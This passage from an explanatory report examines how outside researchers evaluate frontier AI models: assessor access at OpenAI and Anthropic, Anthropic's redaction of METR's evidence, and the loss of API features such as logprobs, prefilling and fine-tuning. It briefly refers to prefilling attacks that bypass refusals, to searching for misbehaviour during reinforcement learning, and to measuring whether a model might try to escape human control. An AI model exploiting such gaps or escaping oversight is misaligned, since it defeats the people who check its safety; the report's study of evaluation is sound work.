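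Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

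The programme also covers different questions from most research on API features. Its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", according to an OpenAI passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This work could reveal far more about a model than any API feature does, but it won't necessarily show what a customer can do with a system prompt or a forced format.

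### When the evidence stays private

Under the October agreement, Anthropic could require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). But for a November study of how much AI was speeding up its own research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

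A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the committee could not have the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement on the central evidence. That is better than trusting Anthropic alone, but it doesn't let other scientists check the reasoning or build on it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks this is a serious problem because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company privately because accounting has agreed rules, but AI safety has few, and Cotra argues that the field can't develop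 standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### Researchers without an agreement

Researchers outside these arrangements have roughly the same access as any other customer, though some can get a little more. After Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, it let researchers apply for continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. This helps researchers repeat earlier experiments, and Opus 4.1 is old enough to have accepted prefilling. But results on a retired model can't show how current ones behave.

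This loss matters because outsiders found many of the weaknesses covered here, often through public logprobs and fine-tuning services. A few selected partners in a programme will probably try fewer ideas, and the provider influences who takes part and what they study.

When a provider closes a feature, researchers can still do much of their work on open-weight models, where they control every setting and can publish results without a provider's approval. Most of what researchers know about why prefilling works comes from these models, because explaining it requires measuring a model's internals, which no commercial API allows.

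Open-weight models are less useful for estimating how vulnerable a particular closed model is. They differed so much in FAR.AI's prefilling study that the results don't show how vulnerable Claude or GPT-6 would be. Researchers can test a provider's classifiers, account checks and refusal labels only on the provider's own service.
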